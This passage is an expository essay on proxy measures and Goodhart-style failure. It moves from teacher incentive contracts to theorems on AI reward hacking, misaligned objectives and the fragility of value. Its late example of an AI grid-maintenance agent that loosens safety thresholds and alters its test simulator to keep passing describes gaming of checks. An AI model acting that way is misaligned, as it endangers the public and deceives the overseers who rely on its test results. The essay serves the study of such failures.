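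Let d be the number of hours of teaching thinking that she drops for each hour she adds to basic skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate can then be written as

rate = (B₁ − d × B₂) / (1 + r × σ² × k)

Here B₁ is the value to the school of one more hour on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of one more hour on thinking. In the denominator, r is the teacher's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the noise in the test, and k is how quickly the cost of teaching basic skills rises once she has adjusted her other hours. The numerator is the value of another hour on basic skills minus the value of the teaching it displaces. The denominator reduces the rate when the test is noisy, but never changes its sign.

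If an hour on thinking is worth three times as much as an hour on basic skills, and each hour added to basic skills displaces a quarter of an hour on thinking (d = 0.25), the numerator is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The school should pay for test scores, but at only a quarter of the rate that would be right if the tasks didn't compete. When d reaches one third, the best rate is zero. Above that it is negative, so the school would want to penalise high scores. But if teachers can lower scores without any loss to themselves, a penalty won't work, and the best rate may be zero even for a perfectly accurate test.

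The student with ten hours is in this position. For her, d is 1, so the net value of an hour of drill is 1 − 5 = −4.

Doing one task can also make another easier. If preparing lessons on basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, d is negative and the best rate is higher than for unrelated tasks. So whether the critics of test-based pay are right depends partly on how the two kinds of teaching interact, which is an empirical question.

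### When a fixed wage is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. A homeowner can easily measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without that care, and every hour of work takes the builder the same effort however he spends it. He will then respond to any bonus for speed by spending every hour on speed, because only those hours earn extra. With a fixed fee, he has no reason to favour either task and will divide his time as the homeowner asks. The fixed fee is therefore best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

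This assumes the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose people enjoy working up to some limit and need incentives only beyond it. If that is wrong, the homeowner has to choose between careless work and very little work.

The principal can also change the job. If one teacher covers basic skills and another covers thinking, the school can pay the first for test scores without drawing the second away from teaching thinking. In the model, when a principal divides many small tasks between two workers, the best division puts the most easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in the other. Restricting activities that compete for a worker's time also encourages the unmeasured work, without any need to reward it. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a reply to Kerr, criticises researchers on management control for coming to neglect methods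 other than incentive pay, as if measuring something and paying for it were enough to get it.

Fast-food chains seem to follow the same logic. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee who let the restaurant decline would lose part of its long-term value, so strong rewards for sales were relatively safe. A salaried manager with the same rewards could have raised sales in ways that harmed the restaurant's future. The companies may also have had other reasons for this arrangement.

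### The angle between what is rewarded and what matters

A principal can use these results to decide how strongly to reward a given measure, but choosing between measures also requires knowing how much each is worth. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that when the agent's pay depends on something other than the principal's objective, the contract generally falls short of the best possible result, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, described performance measures by their risk, which is how much noise they expose the agent to, and their distortion, which is how far they pull effort away from what the principal values.

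Distortion can be calculated for the study-hours example if the student's total hours are no longer fixed at ten. An hour of understanding still adds 5 points to both knowledge and grade, and an hour of drill adds 1 and 8. She can now work as long as she likes, but longer hours become more and more tiring. If she spends x hours on understanding and y on drill, the cost of her effort, in the same units as knowledge, is (x² + y²)/2. The surplus is her knowledge minus this cost:

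surplus = 5x + y − (x² + y²)/2

The best possible choice is five hours of understanding and one of drill, which gives a surplus of 13.

Suppose the student cares only about her reward and the cost of her effort, and the school rewards her with b for every grade point. She will maximise b(5x + 8y) − (x² + y²)/2, so she chooses x = 5b and y = 8b. The surplus becomes

33b − 44.5b²

This peaks at 6.12, or 47 per cent of the best possible surplus, when b is about 0.37. With b = 1, the student gains 33 points of knowledge at a cost of 44.5, so the school would do better to offer no reward. When the measure is distorted, the best reward is therefore weaker and the result is worse.

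The same calculation works for any measure. Draw one arrow whose two coordinates are what an hour of each activity adds to knowledge, here (5, 1), and another for what it adds to the measure, here (5, 8). If the school chooses the best reward rate and θ is the angle between the arrows, then

share of the best possible surplus = cos² θ

The angle between grade and knowledge is about 47 degrees, which gives the 47 per cent. (That the two numbers match is a coincidence.)

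Now suppose the school replaces the written exam with an oral exam. Each hour spent on understanding adds 5 points to the mark and each hour of drill adds none, so the exam's arrow is (5, 0), only 11 degrees from the arrow for knowledge.

| What the school rewards | Hours on understanding | Hours on drill | Surplus | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 1.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 47% |
| Oral exam | 5 | 0 | 12.5 | 96% |
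| Mix: ⅛ grade, ⅞ oral exam | 5 | 1 | 13 | 100% |

The oral exam is incomplete because it leaves out drill, which adds a little to knowledge, but it recovers 96 per cent of the best possible surplus. The grade responds to both activities but gives far too much weight to drill, and it recovers less than half. A measure can correlate perfectly with what matters and still have a large angle, as the grade did among the students who all divided their time 80:20.

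The simple formula assumes that an hour of either activity takes the same effort. If an hour of drill took half as much effort as an hour of understanding, the student would drill more, and the grade would recover only 41 per cent. Noise also affects the choice of measure. Schnedler (2008), in *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, found that the best measure gives extra weight to tasks the agent finds easy, rather than matching exactly what the principal values. Strong rewards for a noisy measure expose the agent to risk, and giving easy tasks extra weight produces more work for the same risk.

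### What a small error can cost

The angle describes how an agent responds to a reward. A more general guarantee covers any agent that maximises a proxy, however it makes its choices. Let U be the true utility and V the proxy, and suppose that V is within ε of U for every available option. Let a* be the option with the highest true utility and â the option with the highest proxy value. Then

U(â) ≥ V(â) − ε ≥ V(a*) − ε

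V(a*) − ε ≥ U(a*) − 2ε

The first and last steps hold because V is never off by more than ε, and the middle one holds because â has the highest proxy value. Maximising the proxy therefore gives a result at most 2ε worse than the best available. If a mark is always within 3 points of a student's knowledge, the study plan with the highest mark leaves the student at most 6 points of knowledge below what the best plan would give.

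For an agent that acts repeatedly, the errors can add up. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered an agent that receives a utility between 0 and 1 at every step and multiplies the value of each later step by a further factor γ, which is less than one. If its utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, its estimate of any plan's total value is wrong by at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ). It therefore loses at most

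2ε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent loses at most 2 out of a possible 100.

Random errors at each step do not simply cancel out. Tětek and colleagues gave an example in which one action is worth 1 and another is worth 1 − 2ε. Random errors of size ε make the two look equally good a quarter of the time, and the agent may then choose the worse one. Its expected loss can therefore be a quarter of the worst-case loss.

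The loss also doesn't grow if the agent can rewrite its own program, because the agent judges every rewrite by a utility function that is nearly right. But an agent that has the correct utility function and sometimes chooses slightly worse actions may accept a rewrite that does great harm later, because discounting makes that harm count for little. In the worst case, the loss at later steps grows exponentially, doubling about every 69 steps when γ = 0.99, until it reaches its maximum. A small, fixed error in the utility function is therefore safer in this model than a small error in choosing actions.

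### One overrated option

Overrating and underrating an option have different effects. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a bound that separates them. In the same notation, the loss from maximising the proxy is at most

minₐ { [U(a*) − U(a)] + [U(a) − V(a)] } + maxₐ { V(a) − U(a) }

The first part is small if there is at least one good option that the proxy doesn't underrate by much. The second part is the most by which the proxy overrates any option, so it is small only if the proxy overrates no option by much.

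Imagine a school choosing among 100 study plans. The best plan would give students 50 points of knowledge, and the school's proxy rates it at 48. The proxy could underrate 98 of the other plans by 30 points each without affecting the choice. But if it rates the remaining plan at 60 when its true value is 10, the school will choose that plan and get 40 points less than the best plan would have given. The bound also gives 40, because its first part is 50 − 60 = −10 and its second is 60 − 10 = 50.

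Buckman and colleagues applied the bound to AI systems that learn how to act from a fixed set of past records, without trying anything new. A system that treats its value estimates from the records as accurate needs them to be accurate for nearly every possible way of acting, because it will tend to pick one it has overrated. They argue that this is likely in practice because most ways of acting are bad and the records contain little information about most of them, so some bad ones will look excellent by chance.

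Their remedy is pessimism, which means marking an option down according to how uncertain its value is. The agent described under the first view was 70 per cent confident in the wrong formula for knowledge, so it spent all ten hours on drill. A pessimistic agent would judge each option by the lower of the two formulas' predictions, which are 37.5 + 2.25y and 50 − 4y for y hours of drill. The lower prediction is highest at two hours of drill, the only division of time for which both formulas give the same value, 42. This is the 80:20 split in the school's records.

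The pessimistic agent avoids the disaster but gives up the 8 points it could have gained by not drilling. Buckman and colleagues argue more generally that pessimism reduces overrating but increases underrating. They confirmed their predictions in experiments on a simple grid environment and four simplified Atari games.

### When to delegate to an agent with different goals

People often rely on agents whose goals differ slightly from their own, such as financial advisers who charge fees. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when it is rational for a principal to rely similarly on an AI system to make a decision. They consider how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and what they call its *reach*, the range of decision problems and options available to it.

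For a principal to be willing to delegate every possible decision to a system, very demanding conditions must hold. Even if the system shares her values, she must trust its beliefs completely. That means that if she learns the system expects any quantity to be at least t, she must expect the same. If their values may differ, the requirement is stricter. Whenever she would prefer one act to another after learning the system's beliefs and values, the system must prefer it too.

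If the principal's values differ at all from the system's, there is some decision she would rather make herself, but she may lose very little by handing it over. When they share beliefs and their utilities differ by at most ε, her loss is at most 2ε.

Delegating a particular decision can make sense even with a much less well-aligned agent. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, however, Alice does better by deciding for herself. She must choose whether to open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8 points. If she decides for herself, she opens it and gets an average of 2 points. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before deciding, so if he shared Alice's goals, he would get her an average of 2.33. But Bob's own payoff from opening the box is equally likely to be 4 points higher or 3 points lower than Alice's, so he sometimes opens the box when she would want it closed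 and sometimes leaves it closed when she would want it opened. Delegating to him therefore gives her an average of only 1.92 points.

The size of the mismatch matters. If Bob's payoff were always within 1 point of Alice's, he would always make the choice she would make with his information, so she should delegate.

Reach can matter even when the agent knows no more than the principal. In another example, Alice is given one of three boxes at random and chooses whether to open it, which earns her 0.67 points on average. Bob has the same beliefs and values but could also be given either of two better boxes, which raises his average to 1.9. Alice would gain by delegating to Bob even if she had to give him one point. Greater reach isn't always an advantage, because it can also give an agent access to options much worse than any Alice has.

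By the same reasoning, a school could let a tutor who cares only about grades decide how long students work, but not how they divide their time.

### Several measures and regular revision

Critics object that these guarantees require knowledge that the designer lacks. The 2ε bound holds only if the proxy is close to the true utility for every option, including untried ones. The formula that fitted the school's records perfectly was still wrong by 50 points for a student who spent ten hours on drill. Even a proxy that is accurate for almost every option can fail if the agent finds one of the exceptions. The school could not work out the angle between grade and knowledge without knowing how much an hour of drill adds to knowledge, which it could not learn from its records.

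Defenders of the second view reply that a school need not rely on a single measure. Giving the grade a weight of one eighth and the oral exam seven eighths recovers the whole surplus, although neither measure does so alone. Companies seem to combine measures for similar reasons. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examined incentive contracts for car dealership managers, using data on how risky, distorted and open to manipulation each performance measure was. Firms appeared to base the main bonus on the best measure available and use others to balance it.

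A supervisor's judgement can correct some of the distortion that remains in an objective measure. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, studied firms that combine the two. Employees have to trust the firm to pay a bonus that depends on the supervisor's opinion. Baker and colleagues found that this promise stops being credible when the objective measure is close enough to perfect, because the firm could then break the promise and still manage well enough with the objective measure alone. Improving an objective measure can therefore leave a firm unable to use the judgement that corrected its remaining faults.

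Adding a measure helps only if it captures something the existing ones miss. Suppose the student can also practise laboratory work, and an hour of practice adds 4 points to what the school cares about but nothing to either exam. The best possible surplus rises from 13 to 21. Even the best mix of the two exams produces only 13, or 62 per cent of what is possible, because no weighting of them gives the student a reason to practise in the laboratory.

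The school might discover the omission by checking its results. Each year it could interview a few students at length, watch them in the laboratory, and compare what it finds with their marks. If a student with a grade of 80 turned out to know very little, the school could reduce the weight on the written exam before the next year began. The proxy then only has to limit the damage done before the next revision, rather than be right for every possible choice. But someone must occasionally assess the hidden outcome in another way, and the approach works less well when the damage is hard to undo, as when a student spends her final year on drill and leaves before the school changes its exams.

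## The third view: maximising a fixed, incomplete measure eventually does harm

Revising a measure every year protects students only if somebody notices in time what it leaves out. Supporters of the third view don't expect people to notice reliably. They argue that an agent that keeps maximising the same incomplete measure will eventually do harm, however sensible the measure looked at the start. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Neth quotes, compares such an agent to the genie in the lamp, from whom "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

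The case for this view rests mostly on theorems. Some cover every incomplete measure of a certain kind, while others prove only that a harmful measure exists, with no estimate of how likely a designer is to choose it.

### Where the resources go

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modelled a person who can change the world only through a powerful robot. A state of the world is a list of features. The person wants more of every feature, and each feature has a lower bound. Every state s has a cost C(s), which rises with each feature, and a resource constraint allows only states with C(s) ≤ 0. The person gives the robot a subset proxy that rises with each feature it includes. The robot then changes the world step by step, by any route the constraint permits, and raises the proxy as far as possible.

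Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, the designers use revenue plus engagement as the proxy.

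Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no feature can fall below zero. True utility is then 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, true utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four features equal 5. The proxy is only 10 at that point and can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The proxy and true utility are then both about 14.1, which leaves the designers worse off than when they started. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, true utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two features the proxy included.

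They proved that if the process settles at some state, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound in that state. They began the proof by supposing that the robot has reached the highest possible proxy value while some unmentioned feature is still above its lower bound.

1. The robot can lower that feature slightly. The proxy ignores the feature, so its value stays the same.
2. The cost of the state falls, which frees some resources.
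3. The robot can spend these resources on a small increase in a feature that the proxy does mention.
4. The proxy is now higher than before, which contradicts the assumption that it was already as high as possible.

In a chemistry course that ends in a written exam, the school can always raise grades by moving another hour from the laboratory to the classroom. A school that maximises grades would do this however much laboratory skill matters, giving up a great deal of skill for a fraction of a mark.

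Neth points out that the proof assumes nothing about how true utility responds to the features in the proxy, so it also covers a proxy that only correlates with what people want. If library visits and knowledge compete for the same resources, a school that maximises visits will reduce knowledge to its minimum.

### When the loss outweighs the gain

Driving a feature to its minimum does no harm if the feature hardly matters. The mark in the oral exam discussed under the second view depends only on hours spent on understanding, so a student with ten hours who maximises her mark will do no drill, which is also the best plan for her knowledge. The argument needs a further condition to show that minimising a feature leads to proxy failure.

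Neth's example of a world with two features, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y), makes it easier to see what that condition might be. Neither feature can fall below zero, true utility is x + y, and the resource constraint is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best possible state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a true utility of 6.64. The proxy measures only happiness. Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with a true utility of 6. The agent first uses up the spare resources and then begins to trade beauty for happiness.

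| Beauty (y) | Most happiness possible (x) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The proxy works well at first because the agent is using spare resources. After that, the agent gives up beauty for happiness, and each unit of beauty given up adds less happiness than the one before: 0.42, then 0.17, then 0.08. The agent makes all these trades because each one raises the proxy, and true utility ends at 4.25.

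Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for this kind of harm is *compactness*. Roughly, a set of states is compact if it includes its boundary and going far enough in any direction leads out of it. The condition is that, for every level of true utility u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a true utility of at least u is compact, ignoring the lower bounds. In other words, any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or bad.

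They proved that this condition holds if and only if every incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. This means that for any level u, however low, and any unmentioned feature, maximising the proxy will eventually bring true utility down to u or below if that feature's lower bound is low enough. In Neth's example, if beauty could fall to −10, the agent would push it there for a gain of less than 0.1 in happiness, and true utility would be about −5.7. The theorem doesn't depend on how the robot searches for improvements.

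Compactness is plausible when returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a feature as the true utility gained per unit of resource spent on it:

sensitivity of feature i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Suppose that utilities and costs add up across features, and that an extra unit of any feature always costs at least some fixed amount. Then compactness holds if each feature's sensitivity falls towards zero as the feature grows.

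Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the harm follows only if the lower bounds are low enough. Suppose the two-feature world starts at (2, 2), with a true utility of 4. Maximising happiness again ends with beauty at zero, but true utility is now 4.25, so the agent has made things slightly better. Compactness still holds, but beauty can't fall far enough to cancel the gain in happiness.

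The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every true utility that has a floor. Suppose we replace x + y with a function that ranks all states in the same order but never falls below zero. The agent will make the same choices, and people will still prefer the starting point of (3, 3) to the result. But compactness now fails, because for a low enough u every state has a true utility of at least u, and the resource constraint alone lets features fall without limit. As Neth argues, an agent can still make things worse when true utility has a floor.

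Neth proposes two conditions in its place. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every state with the highest possible true utility, at least one feature the proxy leaves out is above its minimum. When it holds, maximising the proxy never gives the best possible result. The condition holds in the two-feature world, where the best state contains plenty of beauty, but not for the oral exam, because the best plan for the student's knowledge contains no drill.

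The *Actual Balance* condition holds if some feature the proxy omits starts above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting point. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than if the agent had done nothing. The condition holds when the starting point is (3, 3), because no state without beauty has a true utility above 4.25, but it fails when the starting point is (2, 2).

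Minimal Balance and Actual Balance also require less of a utility function than Compactness, which depends on more than the order in which true utility ranks states. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states compare with the starting state, so people can accept either without believing that value comes in measurable amounts.

If they do believe it, they can calculate the loss. In the two-feature world, maximising happiness gives 2.4 less utility than the best possible result, so it would be worth giving up as much as 2.4 to discover the true utility and maximise that. Maximising happiness lowers utility by 1.75 if the starting point is (3, 3) and raises it by 0.25 if it is (2, 2).

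Neth's conditions describe proxy failure better, but Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is supposed to prove. If we know that the agent will minimise a feature, and that any state without that feature is worse than today's, the harm follows immediately. The disagreement is therefore about whether the condition is true in a given case. Neth defends it by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. A university department that maximises its number of publications can perhaps accept slightly less significant papers, but no number of papers would make up for having no significance at all. This seems right for a department that is doing reasonably well. But where the starting point is far below what resources allow, as at (2, 2), an agent with a crude goal may still do more good than harm.

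The results also cover only where the process ends, not how soon harm begins. Neth accepts that estimating this would take stronger assumptions about how the agent moves through the possible states. An agent that started at (3, 3) and stopped at any point before beauty fell to 2 would have left people better off. Other events may also prevent an agent from driving a feature to its minimum, but it would be unwise to rely on this.

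### Broad and narrow utility functions

Neth concludes that anyone who wants to apply decision theory faces a dilemma. A *broad* utility function, which depends on many features of the world, may capture what people value, but nobody can write it down and calculate with it. People can write down a *narrow* one, which depends on a few features, such as money, but maximising it eventually leads to proxy failure. Neth thinks this is a problem for cost-benefit analysis, for effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources) and for policies that aim only at raising gross domestic product, because each uses a narrow metric as a stand-in for something broad.

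The dilemma depends on the narrow function staying the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed revising it regularly. In their interactive model, the person checks the state of the world at fixed intervals, then gives the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the robot off.

This isn't enough if there is no limit on how wasteful the robot can be. It might destroy a huge amount of a feature the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain in the proxy, and then the safest plan is to switch the robot off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces a feature only when doing so lets it increase something in the proxy. They prove that if the proxy contains the features with the highest sensitivities, any small enough improvement in the proxy also improves true utility.

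Suppose the two-feature world starts at (4, 2), where happiness is plentiful and beauty is scarce. A unit of resource spent on beauty adds four times as much true utility as one spent on happiness, so the person should make beauty the proxy. True utility then rises from 6 to 6.64, at which point both features equal 3.32 and their sensitivities are the same. The person has to stop the agent there, or it will continue to (0, 4.25).

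With more than two features, this method improves the state but may not reach the best one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that it converges to the best state if the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive features and the robot holds all the others constant. Holding the omitted features constant also prevents a fixed proxy from failing, because any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility.

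Neth replies that people use proxies because they can't do what these remedies require. The person must measure every feature, because one that matters little today may have to enter the proxy later. She must also know each feature's sensitivity, which depends on the true utility. And a robot can hardly hold features constant if nobody can measure them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that both kinds of robot would be difficult to build. They add that the robot must not interfere with people's attempts to change its goal, or change the world too quickly for them to react.

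A school can benefit from revising its exams while knowing much less than this. It might know only that laboratory skill has become the more urgent need, but not by how much. In that case, the theorem no longer guarantees that each revision will help.

### Proxies that could never mislead

An AI system can do harm long before it maximises a proxy, because at any stage of training it may raise its score in a way that makes the true result worse. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked which proxies would rule this out completely.

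They compared policies, which are rules for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. A proxy and a true utility are *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

true value of A > true value of B, but proxy value of A < proxy value of B

If no such pair exists, the proxy and the true utility are *unhackable*, so improving the proxy never reduces the true value.

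Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If she rewards it only for the attic, the proxy and the true value are a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth 1 point to her instead of 2. If she rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. The robot may still neglect the kitchen, but switching from one set of rooms to another can never raise the proxy while lowering the true value.

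This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5, while policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.4. The proxy scores A higher, by 0.5 to 0.4, but the owner prefers B, by 1.4 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this result holds in general. If an agent can use any policy, including random ones, a pair of functions is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. This is still true if the agent can use only policies that score well on the proxy.

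This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state, where each weight is how often the policy is expected to take that action there. Each reward function can therefore be drawn as an arrow, like the arrows for grades and knowledge under the second view. If two arrows point in different directions, some small change in behaviour raises the policy's value under one reward function and lowers it under the other. An agent with a full range of random policies can make that change.

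This makes unhackability an extremely strict standard. The oral exam's arrow points in almost the same direction as the arrow for knowledge. But a student who spends an hour less on drill and six minutes more on understanding raises her oral mark by 0.5 and lowers her knowledge by 0.5, so the exam is hackable even though it would be an excellent goal. A proof that a proxy is hackable is therefore weak evidence that maximising it will do harm.

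Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is conservative. They assumed nothing about the path training takes, partly because researchers understand it poorly. They suggest treating learned reward functions as aids to training rather than as specifications to optimise, but say the strictness of their definition weakens this conclusion. They leave open when a hackable proxy might be safe with high probability or under limited optimisation.

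*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what most people would call failure. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the way people behave now. Reward hacking occurs if maximising the proxy gives a lower true value than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses this definition in its proofs, calls it less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. If the reference is the students who spend 80 per cent of their time on understanding, a student with ten hours starts with a knowledge of 42. Maximising the grade is reward hacking because it lowers this to 10, whereas maximising the oral mark raises it to 50.

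Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies also helps. Skalse and colleagues proved that non-trivial unhackable pairs then exist, as with the robot that couldn't act at random. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the small correction that this can fail if the policies all lie along a single line. Our student's policies do, because her only choice is how many of the ten hours to spend on drill. Two measures that add up points per hour must therefore rank her options in the same order or in reverse order, unless one of them gives every option the same score.

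The 2026 paper also contains a result that matters for the first view. An agent might have the right utility function but a wrong model of the world, like the agent that valued knowledge and inferred it with the wrong formula. Such a model is *exploitable* if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. The paper proves that, on large sets of policies, this is essentially unavoidable for any model that doesn't rank them all correctly. Defining utility over the hidden outcome instead of the grade therefore doesn't remove the problem if the agent's model is imperfect. However, this standard is just as strict, and an exploitable model may still lead to good decisions.

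### One wrong value

A designer might accept a few errors in a proxy if it is right almost everywhere. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how much harm such errors could do. In its simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, and people give each one a value between 0 and 1. Researchers train an agent until its values match people's values in all but a small share of states, then let it optimise the world.

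Cross and colleagues call an agent's values catastrophic if the true value of the result always approaches the lowest possible level as the agent becomes more powerful. They proved that if people rate every state below the maximum of 1, an agent's values are catastrophic even when its only error is giving the worst state a value of 1.

Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Both trains should go straight. Turning one of them causes a delay, and turning both causes a crash.

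| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three settings out of four but will choose the crash. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, and one error among them could have the same effect. If the researchers tested 10,000 settings at random, they would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding the error.

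The result is less severe if people consider several states perfect. The agent is then catastrophic only if it underrates every one of those states and overrates the worst one. If 50 states are perfect, this requires at least 51 errors, provided that people's values take at least three levels.

Cross and colleagues' result is consistent with the guarantee described under the second view, that maximising a proxy loses at most 2ε if the proxy is never off by more than ε. They limit how many states the agent gets wrong, while the guarantee limits how wrong it can be about any one state. The railway agent is off by 1 about the crash, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 2, which is no protection on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent were never off by more than 0.05, it couldn't choose the crash.

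A designer who tests a proxy on random examples learns how often it is wrong, but avoiding disaster requires a limit on its largest error. To get that, she needs some reason to think that states she hasn't tested resemble those she has.

In a continuous world, Cross and colleagues proved that a catastrophic proxy exists for every true utility and every level of accuracy short of perfection. They construct it by copying the true utility and adding a very thin spike at the worst state. Knowing that the proxy can't change sharply between similar states would help, because the spike would then have to be wider and easier to find. But in a world with many dimensions, even a wide spike occupies very little space. For example, a spike that spans a tenth of the range in each of ten dimensions fills one ten-billionth of the whole.

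Including every feature doesn't remove the danger either. Cross and colleagues also considered agents whose objectives include all the right features but trade them off differently. In their example, a restaurant's agent has an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it gives up all satisfaction to serve more meals. In Neth's two-feature world, the proxy x + 0.05y includes beauty but gives it too little weight to change the result, so maximising the proxy still leads to a world without beauty and a true utility of 4.25.

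Such an agent at least avoids waste, because it chooses a state in which no feature could increase without another decreasing. Cross and colleagues proved that the outcome can be no worse than the worst of these states. If that state is acceptable, as it might be when two features hardly compete, no error in the weights can cause a disaster.

All these theorems show that bad proxies exist, but they don't show that designers are likely to end up with one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their spiked proxy as "not particularly natural". They expect the most natural proxies to fit human values well when the test is strict. To estimate the danger, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible proxy. Training seems to favour simple functions, and a function that matches people's values everywhere except at the worst state doesn't look simple. But an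 agent that searches for high proxy values will find a spike if there is one, so even an unlikely error deserves attention when the consequences are severe.

### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) came closer to saying what designers should expect. They studied objectives that score an outcome regardless of how the agent produced it. A designer can use such an objective to ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but the agent is also free to use methods nobody foresaw.

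In one of their examples, an electricity company has an AI system maintain the software that runs its grid, and rewards it for keeping outages few and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. To keep passing the tests, it alters the simulator. The company can forbid these tricks once it has thought of them, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

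A robot that acts at random will probably fall over and do no damage, while a superintelligent robot that skilfully maximises a random objective might rearrange the whole world in a way nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold somewhere between these two outcomes and call anything below it catastrophic.

Their theorem gives the least information about people's values that an objective must contain to keep a highly capable agent above the threshold:

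bits ≥ (1 / p) × D

D = v log₂(v / q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v) / (1 − q))

Here v is the safety threshold. The baseline q is the average true value that results from maximising an uninformed objective, plus half its standard deviation. The *attainability* of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The highest attainability of any outcome is p.

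With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, D is about 2.33 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits.

A simplified case shows where this number comes from. Suppose 1 per cent of all outcomes are safe, and the outcomes fall at random into a million groups. The environment determines which group the agent can reach, but the designer doesn't know which it will be. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that the objective ranks highest. The designer therefore needs an objective whose top choice is safe in about half of the groups, which takes about 2.33 bits for each of the million groups.

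But 2.3 million bits is less than 300 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph. If the designer conveyed her values through choices between two options, each choice would carry at most one bit, so she would need at least 2.3 million choices. This is a lot of work but not a prohibitive amount. (The theorem gives only a minimum, so even this much information might not be enough.)

| Baseline | Attainability | Minimum information |
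|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One in a million | 0.3 megabytes |
| One in a trillion | One in a million | 2.4 megabytes |
| 0.01 | One in a billion | 290 megabytes |
| 0.01 | One in a trillion | 290 gigabytes |

Making safe outcomes much rarer has little effect, because the baseline enters the formula through a logarithm. The claim that the burden is prohibitive therefore depends mainly on attainability being far below one in a million.

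Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger total for a coding agent. They estimate that specifying one outcome, a record of everything the agent will observe, might take terabytes, and that a safe objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem is about the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be much less than a full description of it. If one outcome in 100 is safe, picking one out takes fewer than 7 bits, however long the full record is. It would take a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were safe.

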